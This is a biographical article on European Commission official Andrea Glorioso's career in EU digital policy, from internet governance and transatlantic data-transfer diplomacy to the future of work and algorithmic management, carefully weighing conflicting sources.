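# Andrea Glorioso: a career in European digital policy

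## Education, early career and internet governance in Brussels, to 2014

Andrea Glorioso is an Italian official of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), who has spent most of his career on digital policy. He joined the Commission in 2007 or 2008, after a period at a university research centre in Turin. His best-documented work from his first years in Brussels concerns internet governance, the rules, institutions and procedures for managing the internet's shared resources and standards. From June 2014 to 2018 he was Counsellor for the Digital Economy at the EU's diplomatic mission in Washington. He later worked on the future of work, the environmental effects of digital technology, and algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work).

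The Commission proposes EU laws and oversees their application. It is led by commissioners, politicians from each member state who take its formal decisions together. Permanent officials staff its departments, the directorates-general (DGs). Glorioso worked in DG CONNECT, the department for communications networks, content and technology. According to Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, a director-general runs that department under the responsibility of a commissioner. The EU Delegation in Washington is one of the diplomatic missions the EU keeps in countries outside the Union.

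Glorioso was a policy officer in Brussels. In AMLD's *Andrea Glorioso*, a first-person biography for a machine-learning conference, he describes his duties in a later post of the same rank as providing "analysis, assessment and policy options". A commissioner chooses among such options and answers for the choice in public. In early 2014 the commissioner for digital policy was Neelie Kroes, whose own advisers worked between her and the department. One of them, Thibaut Kleiner, supervised internet policy for her from September 2011 until he took over a DG CONNECT unit in January 2014, according to the European Commission's *Thibaut Kleiner* (2025). Because officials, advisers and the commissioner all handle a paper before the Commission adopts it, its contents are poor evidence of what any one official thought.

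### Education and first jobs

Most public information about Glorioso's early years comes from biographies published by conferences and institutes. The fullest is *Andrea Glorioso*, which the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel put online in about 2022. He took a first degree in political science and sociology at the University of Padua, then a master's in intellectual property law from the University of Turin and the WIPO Worldwide Academy, the teaching arm of the World Intellectual Property Organization. He received the highest honours in both. English-language biographies call the Padua degree an MA, an MSc or a *laurea*, but these appear to be the same qualification.

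He also holds a postgraduate diploma in information technology law from the Centro Studi Informatica Giuridica, an Italian institute, and two qualifications through the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats: one in international diplomatic law, with the University of Malta, and one in global internet governance. No biography gives dates for these qualifications. His old staff page at the Nexa Center, the Turin research centre where he worked in 2006 and 2007, lists the law diploma but not the Diplo courses, so he probably took those after he left for Brussels.

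His first jobs were technical. He worked as a software developer and project manager for several multinational firms, which the biographies do not name. In Florence he was technology coordinator at Centro Tempo Reale, a research centre for contemporary music, and technical director of the Chamber of Commerce's Media Innovation Unit. According to the Nexa Center page, he was also technical coordinator of AGNULA, an EU-backed project on free audio software, and technical adviser to two European research networks. When that page was written, he sat on the management board of another EU project, MUSIC, and was responsible for its open-source strategy. He had worked in EU research programmes for some years before he joined the European Commission, which ran them.

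At the Nexa Center, which belongs to the Polytechnic University of Turin and studies the internet's effects on society, he researched copyright licences based on sharing rather than exclusion. Sources disagree about his position there. Bruegel calls him the centre's Executive Director, while the centre's own page lists him as an "assistant researcher". Creative Commons' *COMMUNIA* (2007) lists him as project manager in its report on the first meeting of a network of more than 35 organisations concerned with the digital public domain, which was funded by the Commission and coordinated from Turin. He may have held all three positions at different times, since the centre was new. In *Tu vuò fa' l'amerikano* (2014), a message to the Nexa mailing list, he joked that he had been at Nexa before it officially existed. Still, the two lower titles come from the centre itself and a report written at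 the time, while Bruegel's biography dates from some fifteen years later.

### When he joined the Commission

Biographies of Glorioso differ on when he joined the Commission in Brussels. Crowdsourcing Week's *Andrea Glorioso*, from his Washington years, and the Nexa Center's *Il digitale è politico* (2018), the notice for a talk he gave in Turin, give the year as 2007. Bruegel and AMLD give 2008. *Andrea Glorioso* from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, and *Andrea Glorioso* from the 2015 State of the Net conference give no starting year but state that he had worked for the Commission in Brussels for eight years before he moved to the United States.

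Eight full years before June 2014 would mean the middle of 2006, which is hard to believe because the COMMUNIA meeting took place on 28 September 2007 and Creative Commons thanked him as its project manager a week later. Counting calendar years from 2007 to 2014 inclusive does give eight, however. The two biographies with that figure have almost identical wording, so they count as one source.

That leaves late 2007 or some point in 2008. Crowdsourcing Week says he joined in 2007, while Bruegel describes him as a civil servant, and AMLD as a policy officer, since 2008. A first contract in late 2007 and a permanent post soon afterwards would reconcile these accounts, but none of the biographies gives a month or a type of contract. AMLD's biography is in his own voice, and Crowdsourcing Week's matches it nearly sentence for sentence, so both years probably come from him and the date remains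 uncertain.

### His subjects in Brussels

The biographies are more consistent about what he worked on. Every biography that lists his Brussels subjects includes cybersecurity, personal data protection and internet governance, and most add cloud computing. Only Crowdsourcing Week includes the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections), and only Bruegel includes European and global standardisation policy. None of these lists includes artificial intelligence. The biographies don't link him to a particular law or decision, and for most of these subjects the lists are the only information available.

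Internet governance is the exception, because he discussed it on public mailing lists. In *Evidence-based policy-making and impact assessments for Internet-related policies* (2013), he forwarded to the Nexa list a question he had first put to the Internet Governance Caucus, a civil-society group, and invited comments. That May, under the subject line *Un osservatorio europeo per Internet* (2013), he corrected a report about the Commission's planned Global Internet Policy Observatory. He wrote that it was to be global, not merely European, and that "we" had brought in Brazil and the African Union from the start. In October he used his Commission address to circulate Kroes's call for public views on internet governance (*Neelie Kroes*, 2013). The Commission published its position four months later.

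### The Communication of February 2014

The European Commission's *Internet Policy and Governance*, adopted on 12 February 2014, is a Communication, a paper that sets out Commission policy to the other EU institutions without the force of law. The Commission said it was acting because governments and others had come to disagree more sharply about how to run the internet, and because revelations of mass surveillance and fear of cybercrime had damaged public trust. It argued that a continued loss of confidence could slow innovation and push countries towards national or regional arrangements that would split the network.

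The Commission also wanted a common European position before NETmundial, a world meeting on internet governance that Brazil was to host in April 2014. In October 2013 the heads of the internet's main technical organisations had called for faster "globalisation" of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the domain-name system, and of the IANA functions, which include managing the root of that system and allocating blocks of internet addresses. ICANN was a body under Californian law, and the US government was the only government with a contractual tie to it. EURid's *EC to pursue role as honest broker in future global negotiations* (2014) reproduces the press release, in which Kroes said the next two years would be critical in "redrawing the global map of Internet governance".

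The Commission asked for a clear timeline for globalising ICANN but proposed no dates, and it committed to working out how to globalise the IANA functions without endangering the stability of the domain-name system. It preferred to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion meeting that grew out of a United Nations summit, and to hold dialogues on single issues rather than found new bodies. It did not call for a new international treaty.

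The Commission chose "multistakeholder" governance, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society share in decisions. It said that a process claiming the name had to be transparent, include and balance the parties it affected, and be accountable, with some means of redress. It also said that such processes should not affect the ability of public authorities to carry out their responsibilities, including their right to regulate where necessary. These two commitments can conflict, and the paper has no rule for cases in which a multistakeholder body and a legislature disagree.

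The Commission also planned to begin technical development of the observatory in 2014, with an indicative €500,000 from the EU research budget. It would consult on how to involve outsiders in European internet policy, review conflicts when several countries' laws apply to the same online activity, and report on progress in 2015. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, responded the same day in *Commission Policy on Internet Governance Guarantees Support for Free Global Internet* (2014). It welcomed the paper as constructive but found many questions about the actual reform unanswered.

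Section 6, on technical standards, caused the most trouble for Glorioso. Its premise was that the design of internet protocols can affect privacy, security and freedom of expression. The Commission praised engineers for their existing work on such effects, including privacy guidance for new protocols, but said that even in open technical discussions experts often took the key decisions "in the absence of broad stakeholder representation". It proposed workshops with specialists in law, ethics, economics and other fields, and encouraged all parties to set up "structured mechanisms" through which outsiders could take part in technical decisions early and regularly. It said these mechanisms should aim to keep technical decisions consistent with human rights.

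### The exchange with the engineers

Glorioso announced the Communication on the day it was adopted, in a message that Johnson (2014), in *Internet Policy & Governance*, forwarded to another list. The next day he wrote to the Cooperation Working Group of RIPE, a forum of European network operators, and sent nearly the same text to a list of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards. In the RIPE message, *On the Communication from the European Commission*, Glorioso (2014) introduced himself as "one of the persons working on the Communication". His signature listed DG CONNECT's international relations unit and a Task Force on Internet Policy Development. He wrote that he was "very much in listening mode" and would sometimes have to check the Commission's position before answering. Below his signature, he included a standard notice that the views were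 his own.

That modest phrase about working on the Communication is the best evidence of his part in it. The published text lists no drafters, so it doesn't show which passages, if any, he wrote.

Alain Van Gaever, co-chair of the working group, replied on 14 February with three questions about section 6. He asked what the proposal would mean in practice for engineers, what a good result would look like, and how the "European Internet industry" differed from the industry elsewhere (Van Gaever, 2014). Glorioso promised a reply on 19 February and sent it on 25 February, this time from a private address and with the line "I speak only for myself".

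Glorioso explained that the Commission had deliberately left the "how" open because it did not believe in a top-down approach to the internet. He thought contact between officials and engineers should be structured, since an engineer's occasional email to an acquaintance in the Commission does not scale. It should also be regular, which makes early contact easier, although officials cannot always speak freely about a law still under negotiation. Finally, it should be inclusive, which he distinguished from merely open. He acknowledged that anyone could join an engineers' mailing list, but anyone could also read the Commission's work programme, consultations and impact assessments online, and he knew that most outsiders would get lost in them.

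The adjectives come from section 6, and Glorioso supplied the reasoning. He went further than the Commission on one point. Engineers often complained that public authorities intervened too late, and he replied that participants in a technical discussion could instead be held responsible for making sure their decisions were compatible with the law. He also said, as a personal view, that almost all internet technology has significant effects on public policy. Asked what a good result would look like, he said he did not understand the question.

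In his reply of 28 February, Van Gaever agreed that engineers and governments each felt left out by the other, but he insisted that the existing arrangements worked and doubted that the Commission knew exactly what it wanted to change. He hoped it had studied anatomy before "performing surgery on a healthy patient". Talk of a "European" internet also worried him, because there was only one internet. He proposed a workshop on the technical community's "playing field" and asked whether the Commission had set aside money and staff for it.

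Glorioso replied within hours from his Commission address. He had the stronger argument on the single internet. He quoted five passages in which the Commission committed itself to an unfragmented network, and pointed out that section 6 referred to a European internet *industry*, not a European internet. He also corrected the idea that the Commission wanted a channel only between governments and engineers, since academics and civil society were to take part too. He said nobody was prescribing anything, because the Commission had offered workshops and an encouragement, neither of which was binding law. He welcomed a workshop, disliked the phrase "playing field" because it sounded adversarial, and answered the question about resources by asking whether the engineers had set any aside themselves.

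None of this resolved Van Gaever's central doubt about what the Commission would finally count as a good outcome. Glorioso replied only that the goal was "reasonably clear" and that both sides would first have to settle what engagement meant and how to measure its success. He suggested glossaries to help officials and engineers understand each other's vocabulary, and online tools to supplement meetings and mailing lists. These small, concrete suggestions were his own, and neither is in section 6. The address he wrote from is little help in telling whether he was speaking for himself or the Commission, since he wrote "we are suggesting" from his private account and "I personally think" from his official one.

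The argument moved to other lists when the Commission reused section 6 in its submissions to NETmundial. Glorioso (2014) posted these to the Internet Architecture Board's list on 10 March, in *Contributions of the European Commission to the NETmundial meeting*. A participant on another list, 1net, read the passage as a call for oversight of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Glorioso (2014) rejected this on 26 March, in *On the contribution(s) of the European Commission to NETmundial*. He wrote that the word "oversight" did not occur in the passage, that workshops and wider participation were not oversight, and that the Commission would have named the IETF if it had meant it. His reading of the passage was accurate, but the suspicion was understandable, because the Commission had asked for technical decisions to be consistent with human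 rights and, one section earlier, had reserved the right of public authorities to regulate.

In March 2014 the US government agreed to begin reforming ICANN and the IANA functions, according to *Fighting for a free and open internet* (2014), and NETmundial met in April. Later that year the member states' governments prepared a joint text, the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Conclusions on Internet Governance* (2014), which welcomed the Communication. Glorioso had left Brussels by then. On 28 May he told the Nexa list that the Commission, "in its infinite and inscrutable wisdom", was sending him to Washington, and that he would start on about 16 June.

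## Counsellor for the Digital Economy in Washington, 2014 to 2018

Glorioso worked at the EU Delegation in Washington from June 2014 until January 2018. Several biographies give the month he started, but only *The Future of AI in Europe* (2018), a speaker list from the Brussels trade-policy think tank ECIPE, gives the month he left. Bruegel and AMLD give only the years, which match these dates. Bruegel calls him an "EU diplomat" for this period, and Counsellor is a diplomatic rank.

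The biographies describe the job in nearly identical words, so they amount to a single account of his duties. He was the liaison between the EU and the US on policy, regulation and research concerning the internet and information technology. Some biographies, including those from the American magazine Worth and from Crowdsourcing Week, add that this covered the EU's Digital Single Market strategy.

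According to Bruegel's slightly different version, he dealt with "U.S. stakeholders", a term that would include companies, trade associations and campaigners as well as the government. This fits his public engagements better, since representatives of companies or their trade associations sat on three of the four panels for which both a date and a subject are known. None of the biographies mentions him negotiating an agreement.

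### His title

Glorioso's biographies mostly give his title as "Counsellor for the Digital Economy", but event organisers often listed him as "Counsellor, Digital Agenda and ICT" (information and communication technologies). These are clearly the same job, because the State of the Net and ITIF profiles have one title in the heading and the other in the first sentence.

Only one dated source gives Glorioso a title that includes "cyber". Technology Policy Institute's *Innovation, Regulation, and the EU's Digital Single Market Strategy* (2015), which announced a panel on 11 June 2015, lists him as "Counselor, Digital Economy / Cyber". ITIF co-hosted the panel and used "Digital Agenda and ICT" instead. The Washington biographies mention cybersecurity only as something he had worked on in Brussels. He may well have handled some cyber matters at the Delegation, but one line in a programme is weak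 evidence of that, and he called himself "Counsellor for the Digital Economy" in his later first-person biography.

### Explaining the Digital Single Market

The Commission presented the Digital Single Market strategy on 6 May 2015, according to the host of a Brookings event in Washington later that month (Brookings, 2015). Its purpose was to remove barriers to online activity between EU countries. Brookings' *The Digital Single Market* (2015) summarised its aims as better access to digital goods and services, room for digital networks and services to expand, and as much growth in the digital economy as possible. The proposals included common rules for buying goods online, better cross-border parcel delivery, more integrated telecoms regulation and a lighter burden from differing VAT regimes.

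Much of this mattered little to Americans. According to ITIF's *Innovation, Regulation, and the EU's Digital Single Market Strategy* (2015), one exception was a section on online platforms, because some European officials wanted a general regulatory framework for platforms they considered "essential". The Commission was also opening a competition inquiry into online commerce.

Those concerns were behind the 11 June panel at the National Press Club. The organisers asked how the strategy would affect economies on both sides of the Atlantic, and especially incentives to innovate. Glorioso was the only EU official among the speakers, who included Richard Allan, Facebook's vice president of policy for Europe; Daniel Sepulveda, who coordinated international communications policy at the US State Department; and Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. He therefore answered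 for the strategy in front of a company it might affect and a US official with an interest in it. The Technology Policy Institute later put a video online, but the organisers' written notices do not summarise his defence of the strategy or the other speakers' arguments.

*EU Delegation to the US, Public Workshop on the Digital Single Market* (2015), a set of notes posted on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's website on 3 December, gives a fuller account of a public workshop that the Delegation held on the strategy that winter. The workshop dealt with the Commission's consultation on online platforms, cloud computing and data, the collaborative economy, and the liability of intermediaries (the companies and organisations that carry or host other people's content).

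An EU speaker said the existing liability rules required intermediaries to act "expeditiously" when someone notified them of illegal material, but some member states took this to mean 24 hours and others six months. The Commission had not decided whether or how to fix this problem. The speaker suggested, as a personal idea and not an EU position, that intermediaries could audit samples of their content after publication.

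The Americans present mostly disliked this direction. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, argued that an intermediary can keep removed material from reappearing only by monitoring what everyone posts, and that EU law ruled out a general duty to monitor. A speaker for the Organization for Transformative Works, a non-profit that hosts users' creative work, said that obligations suited to YouTube would force the organization to close. The organization had 90 million page views a week and relied entirely on volunteers. The Internet Association, a trade body, credited clear limits on liability for the success of many American start-ups.

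The EU side replied that it needed data, not just assertions, and pointed participants to the consultation questionnaire. The US Chamber of Commerce in turn asked the Commission for evidence, for example that people distrusted cloud computing. When another participant suggested that the EU was singling out American companies in competition cases, the answer was that 80% of the targets were European and that American firms complained more in public.

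The notes do not identify the EU speaker or record Glorioso as present, so these arguments cannot be attributed to him. They are still a good guide to the Delegation's liaison work in his time. Officials explained a policy before the Commission had settled it, heard objections from the people it might affect, and tried to turn those objections into evidence Brussels could use.

### Data transfers and the end of Safe Harbor

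Glorioso's best-documented subject in Washington was the transfer of personal data from Europe to the US. His first panel on data flows was on 24 February 2015, at the launch of ITIF's *Cross-Border Data Flows Enable Growth in All Industries* (2015). The report argued that mining, retail, finance and manufacturing firms depended on data from other countries, and that consumers benefited through cheaper and safer products. According to the event notice, ITIF's *The Importance of Cross-Border Data Flows for Traditional Industries* (2015), the panel would discuss how the US and like-minded countries could lead on trade policies that let companies share data easily. Glorioso spoke alongside an Oracle executive, a US trade official and the policy director of BSA, a software trade association.

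In its notice, ITIF complained of "protectionist policies" in many countries without naming the EU. But EU law restricts the export of personal data, so he was probably there to explain the European position to a sceptical audience. The notice has no summary of his remarks.

In October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Safe Harbor agreement, which had allowed American companies to bring personal data from Europe since 2000. Some 4,500 companies were using it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Data Privacy* (2016), the court found that the agreement did not meet EU data protection standards, largely because of US surveillance programmes. The EU and the United States had been negotiating improvements since late 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about those programmes, and now needed a replacement quickly.

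On 25 January 2016 Glorioso joined a panel on the ruling at State of the Net, an annual internet policy conference in Washington. The other panellists were Bijan Madhani of the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University. The panel's questions were what the situation meant for business and transatlantic relations, and whether two such different privacy regimes could ever be reconciled (State of the Net, *The Collapse of the EU Safe Harbor*, 2016). Domain Mondo (2016) lists a 59-minute recording of the panel.

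Justin Antonipillai of the US Department of Commerce spoke first. He said one of the American negotiators' main aims was to educate the Commission about the limits and safeguards that applied to US intelligence and law enforcement agencies. He also said his department was committed to several kinds of privacy remedy for EU citizens.

*Privacy Highlights from State of the Net* (2016), a blog post by the law firm WilmerHale, describes what Glorioso said next as a "rebuttal" of sorts. He said a revision of Safe Harbor was to be expected, because the framework was more than 15 years old and no longer matched the way companies used data. He also called the Judicial Redress Act important. That bill, then before Congress, was meant to give Europeans some rights to sue US agencies over their personal data. He saw a problem in Safe Harbor's reliance on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for enforcement,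 because the FTC is an independent agency and no such framework could legally bind it to do anything.

His first point was true but made the revision sound more routine than it was. The internet had changed since 2000, as the Congressional Research Service also notes, but the court had objected mainly to surveillance, not to the agreement's age. The Judicial Redress Act was closer to the court's concern because it dealt with how Europeans could hold the US government to account. The point about the FTC was separate and harder for the Department of Commerce to answer. American negotiators could describe what the FTC was likely to do about a company that broke its promises, but according to Glorioso, they could not commit the agency to doing it.

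WilmerHale reports no direct reply to him. Terrell McSweeny, an FTC commissioner who also spoke at the conference, admitted there were "a legitimate set of legal differences" and that surveillance was still an open question, but thought a deal was possible. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner whose case had brought down Safe Harbor, suggested that European countries were as much to blame for mass surveillance as the US. That was awkward for the European side too, and the blog post records no response from Glorioso. The post is a law firm's short summary, not a transcript, so he may have said more.

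Eight days after the panel, the EU and the US announced an agreement in principle on a successor, the Privacy Shield. Glorioso discussed it in Washington on 24 March 2016 with Ted Dean, a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Commerce, and Nancy Scola, a Politico journalist. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *Consumer Privacy Across The Atlantic* (2016) billed the event as a meeting with officials from "the entities that negotiated" the Privacy Shield, meaning the Commission and the Department of Commerce. The page doesn't show that Glorioso himself took part in the negotiations, and it doesn't report what he or Dean said at the event.

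He probably moderated data protection sessions at two other events in 2015. Privacy + Security Academy, which runs conferences and training on the subject, lists the moderator only as the Delegation's "Counsellor for the Digital Economy", a title Glorioso held throughout that year. One session was about the Safe Harbor ruling and the other about what would change under the EU's planned data protection regulation.

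### Other appearances, and the absence of AI

There is little else in the public record of his time in Washington. State of the Net has a speaker profile of him from 2015, a year before the Safe Harbor panel, but it lists no session. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) also has a biography of him, which must date from 2015 or later because it mentions a fellowship that began that year. The biography names no event or topic, so it isn't evidence that he took a position on child safety online.

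He also wrote an article on EU-US relations for The Cipher Brief, a publication on national security. His author page there gives no date for the article but shows its opening, which describes the EU and the US as close allies for decades and "partners of first resort", a phrase he credits to Hillary Clinton and a serving US secretary. This is standard diplomatic language and doesn't indicate what he went on to argue.

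None of the events with a known subject was about artificial intelligence, none of his Washington biographies lists it among his duties, and it does not come up in WilmerHale's account of his remarks. The closest reference in that account is a comment by McSweeny, who wanted to help security researchers assess the fairness of algorithms, among other things. ITIF's profile of Glorioso misleadingly lists a 2020 discussion of AI in recruitment under his Washington title, although he had left the Delegation more than two years earlier.

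Glorioso may have mentioned AI in passing in one of the recorded panels. A larger gap in the record is that his last dated appearance as Counsellor was in March 2016, and he stayed for another 22 months. The public record is therefore reasonable evidence that AI was not one of his main subjects in the first half of the posting, but very weak evidence about the second half.

### The Columbia fellowship and his departure

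While in Washington, Glorioso was also a fellow of Columbia University's Institute for Tele-Information, a communications research centre in New York. Bruegel and AMLD both date the fellowship to 2015 and 2016. ECIPE still described him as a fellow in June 2018, but organisers often reuse old biographies, and his first-person biography describes the fellowship as past. None of these sources mentions a research topic, a publication or whether he spent time in New York.

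By June 2018 Glorioso was back in Brussels as a policy officer in DG CONNECT. Peter Fatelnig, a senior manager at the Commission since 1998, arrived in Washington that year as the Delegation's Minister-Counsellor for Digital Economy Policy, according to his biography for SXSW, a festival and conference in Texas. Minister-Counsellor is a more senior rank than Counsellor. The biography doesn't mention Glorioso or give the month Fatelnig arrived, so it is unclear whether Fatelnig took over Glorioso's post or filled a new one with wider responsibilities. It lists AI among the European policies Fatelnig presented in the US.

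## From the future of work to AI governance, since 2018

After returning from Washington, Glorioso stayed at DG CONNECT until at least 2021, working on the future of work and then on the links between digital and environmental policy. By June 2022 he had moved to DG EMPL, the Commission department for employment, social affairs and inclusion, where he worked on algorithmic management, among other subjects. Algorithmic management overlaps with the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence proposed by the Commission in April 2021 and in force since August 2024. No known document shows him working on the Act itself, or on AI policy between the EU and the United States.

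### The future of work at DG CONNECT

Glorioso was back in DG CONNECT by June 2018, but the earliest dated source for what he worked on there is the 2020 programme of Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. It lists him as "Policy Officer, Future of Work". He could have taken on that portfolio at any point in the intervening year and a half. In his biography for the same conference series, he describes the subject as the impact of digitisation on EU labour markets, which is broader than AI, and does not mention AI.

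Glorioso appeared at events about AI, including ECIPE's *The Future of AI in Europe* in June 2018 and the 2020 discussion of AI in recruitment listed on his ITIF profile. Neither source includes his remarks.

The organisers of the Lausanne event devoted the session to how AI might transform the economy: whether it would destroy or create jobs, how it affected hiring, and how countries could maintain social protection. The other speakers included David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Richard Baldwin, a trade economist in Geneva. Enrique Fernández-Macías (2020), of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave a talk called *Robots in Europe*. The talk's page dates the session to the morning of 29 January 2020. His slot was 15 minutes, so Glorioso's was probably short too.

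Glorioso called his talk "'So far, so good': surviving the fall from the Peak of Inflated Expectations". The peak is the stage in the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle" when people expect too much of a new technology, before they become disappointed and then find its real uses. "So far, so good" comes from an old joke about a man who falls from a tall building and says it as he passes each floor. The title suggests that Glorioso thought expectations of AI were too high and was interested in what would happen when they fell. Without a text or recording of the talk, it is impossible to tell whether he meant hopes for the technology, fears about jobs, or both.

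Glorioso was at the conference to talk about work, which fits his job title. He was not among the listed speakers at its separate session on AI and governance that afternoon.

### Digital and environmental policy, 2020 and 2021

According to Bruegel, Glorioso worked on the relationship between the "digital and the green transitions" in 2020 and 2021, while still at DG CONNECT. He was listed as working on the future of work at the end of January 2020, so he either changed subject later that year or covered both for a time.

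The new portfolio covered how the digital sector could reduce its own environmental damage, including from the electricity that data centres use. It also covered how digital technology could help other sectors reduce theirs, for instance through software that cuts a building's heating. These aims can conflict, because the tools that save energy elsewhere also need equipment and power. Bruegel does not connect him to a particular law, study or event on the subject.

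Glorioso worked at DG CONNECT, the lead department for the AI Act, when the Commission proposed the Act. This is weak evidence that he had any part in it, because the department also handles areas such as telecoms, cybersecurity and research funding, and the only subject Bruegel gives for him in 2021 is the environment.

### Employment policy at DG EMPL

Bruegel's biography lists DG EMPL as his current department, where he coordinates its activities for the European Year of Youth, an EU campaign in 2022. It also places him at DG CONNECT in 2021, so he probably moved at the end of that year or in the first half of 2022.

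A Commission letter, *Study exploring the social, economic and legal context and trends of telework* (Uebe, 2022), confirms that he was there by 10 June 2022. In it, Max Uebe, head of DG EMPL's "Future of Work, Youth Employment" unit, asked recipients to help contractors who were gathering information through surveys and interviews. The study also covered the right to disconnect, a worker's right to ignore work messages outside working hours. It aimed to examine how flexibility in the time and place of work would develop, and to inform the debate about how the EU should respond.

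The Commission had contracted the research firm Visionary Analytics to do the research with another organisation, Notus, and national experts. Uebe told anyone with questions to write to the team managing the study and copy in two officials, Krisztina Boros and Glorioso. Glorioso therefore had some part in overseeing the study, though the letter doesn't specify what it was.

The Bruegel biography lists youth employment beside remote work and algorithmic management, then adds "yes, there is a connection". The letter also helps explain this remark, since at the least one unit handled both subjects. The subjects were connected in practice too, because working remotely can make it harder for young people to build a career, according to the event summary in Bruegel's *Blending physical and virtual* (2021).

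That summary covers a panel on which Glorioso did not sit, but it helps explain why telework had become a policy question. Before the pandemic, 85% of European workers had never teleworked. When it began, half of high-paid workers could switch to working from home, compared with 29% of low-paid workers. Many wanted to keep the flexibility, but they also risked isolation and unlimited working hours. The EU's framework agreement on telework dated from 2002, and the summary's author, Monika Grzegorczyk, saw room for better regulation.

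Glorioso was one of 18 speakers at a Bruegel conference on the future of work on 7 June 2022. The others included Erik Brynjolfsson and Carl Frey, economists known for their research on automation. Bruegel's event page has no record of what Glorioso said (Bruegel, 2022).

### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the subject in Glorioso's biographies closest to AI governance. For example, software may manage a courier who delivers meals through an app. It selects the orders she may take, estimates how long each trip should last, tracks her phone and records how often she refuses work. It then uses these records to calculate a score. Couriers with high scores get the first choice of shifts, and if her score falls too far, the system suspends her account. Her score may have fallen because of a closed road or a week of illness, but the software has no data on either, and she may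 not know a manager she can ask.

The courier's case raises the usual questions of AI governance: which data the company may collect, what it must tell her about the score, who can reverse the suspension, and who is responsible if it was a mistake. Unlike in many other uses of AI, the person affected depends on the company for her income, so it is hard for her to refuse the system or complain about it.

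EU law answers some of these questions. The Progressive Post, a magazine published by a Brussels think tank, explains how the platform work directive builds on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The directive gives workers and national authorities access to key information about automated systems, partly to prevent sudden changes that harm workers. Workers can also ask for human intervention, challenge a decision and have it reviewed. So the courier could find out whether refusing orders lowers her score. The directive also requires a person to make any decision to suspend her account, so the automatic suspension in this example would be unlawful.

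These protections apply only to people who work through digital platforms. A warehouse employee whose handheld scanner sets the pace and reports delays may be managed in much the same way, but has to rely on general privacy and employment law.

The AI Act fills part of the gap. It classes AI systems as high-risk when employers use them to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance. Such systems must allow for human oversight, and employers must inform workers before using them. But the Act applies only to software that counts as AI. It would cover a model trained on past couriers' records to predict who will perform badly, but it might not cover a fixed rule that suspends anyone below a score chosen by a manager, although the effect on the courier would be the same. This is a good reason to treat algorithmic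 management as a subject in its own right and not just as a branch of AI regulation.

The EU has since moved in that direction. In September 2024 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen instructed Roxana Mînzatu, the incoming commissioner for employment and skills, to work on "an initiative on algorithmic management", according to Social Europe's *Open Letter*. On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), with recommendations to the Commission under the treaty article that lets Parliament request a legislative proposal. Both steps came more than two years after the last dated evidence of Glorioso at DG EMPL. Bruegel's biography establishes only that algorithmic management was one of his subjects in about 2022, and his own views on it are not on record.

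### The AI Act and transatlantic work

Glorioso's subject and the timing suggest that he may have had a role in the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal already treated AI for managing workers as high-risk, and the EU institutions were still negotiating the text when he worked on algorithmic management. He would have had good reason to follow the negotiations, and colleagues may have asked for his comments. But the Bruegel biography does not mention the Act, although it includes details such as his work on the right to disconnect and the Year of Youth.

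He left Washington in January 2018, more than three years before the Act was proposed, so there is even less support for the idea that he explained it to Americans. The FOSI and ITIF profiles still give his old diplomatic title, but the Lausanne programme shows that he held the future-of-work post in Brussels by January 2020.

The Delegation did take up the subject after he left. In 2021 it hosted an event with Lucilla Sioli, then a director at DG CONNECT, on the AI package that included the proposed Act. According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, she said the package made the EU's AI principles "implementable and usable" and would provide a level playing field for developing and deploying AI. Glorioso was working on environmental policy in Brussels that year. Isabel Hahn was the Delegation's AI policy officer in July 2025.

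The conference and the letter of June 2022 are the last dated records of Glorioso's career, and his post since then is unknown. He may well have changed jobs, since he spent about three and a half years in Washington and then worked on at least three different portfolios in the next four and a half. No document shows that he returned to Washington after 2022. If he did, he could have worked on the Act during its final negotiations and entry into force, when American companies had most reason to ask the Delegation about it.
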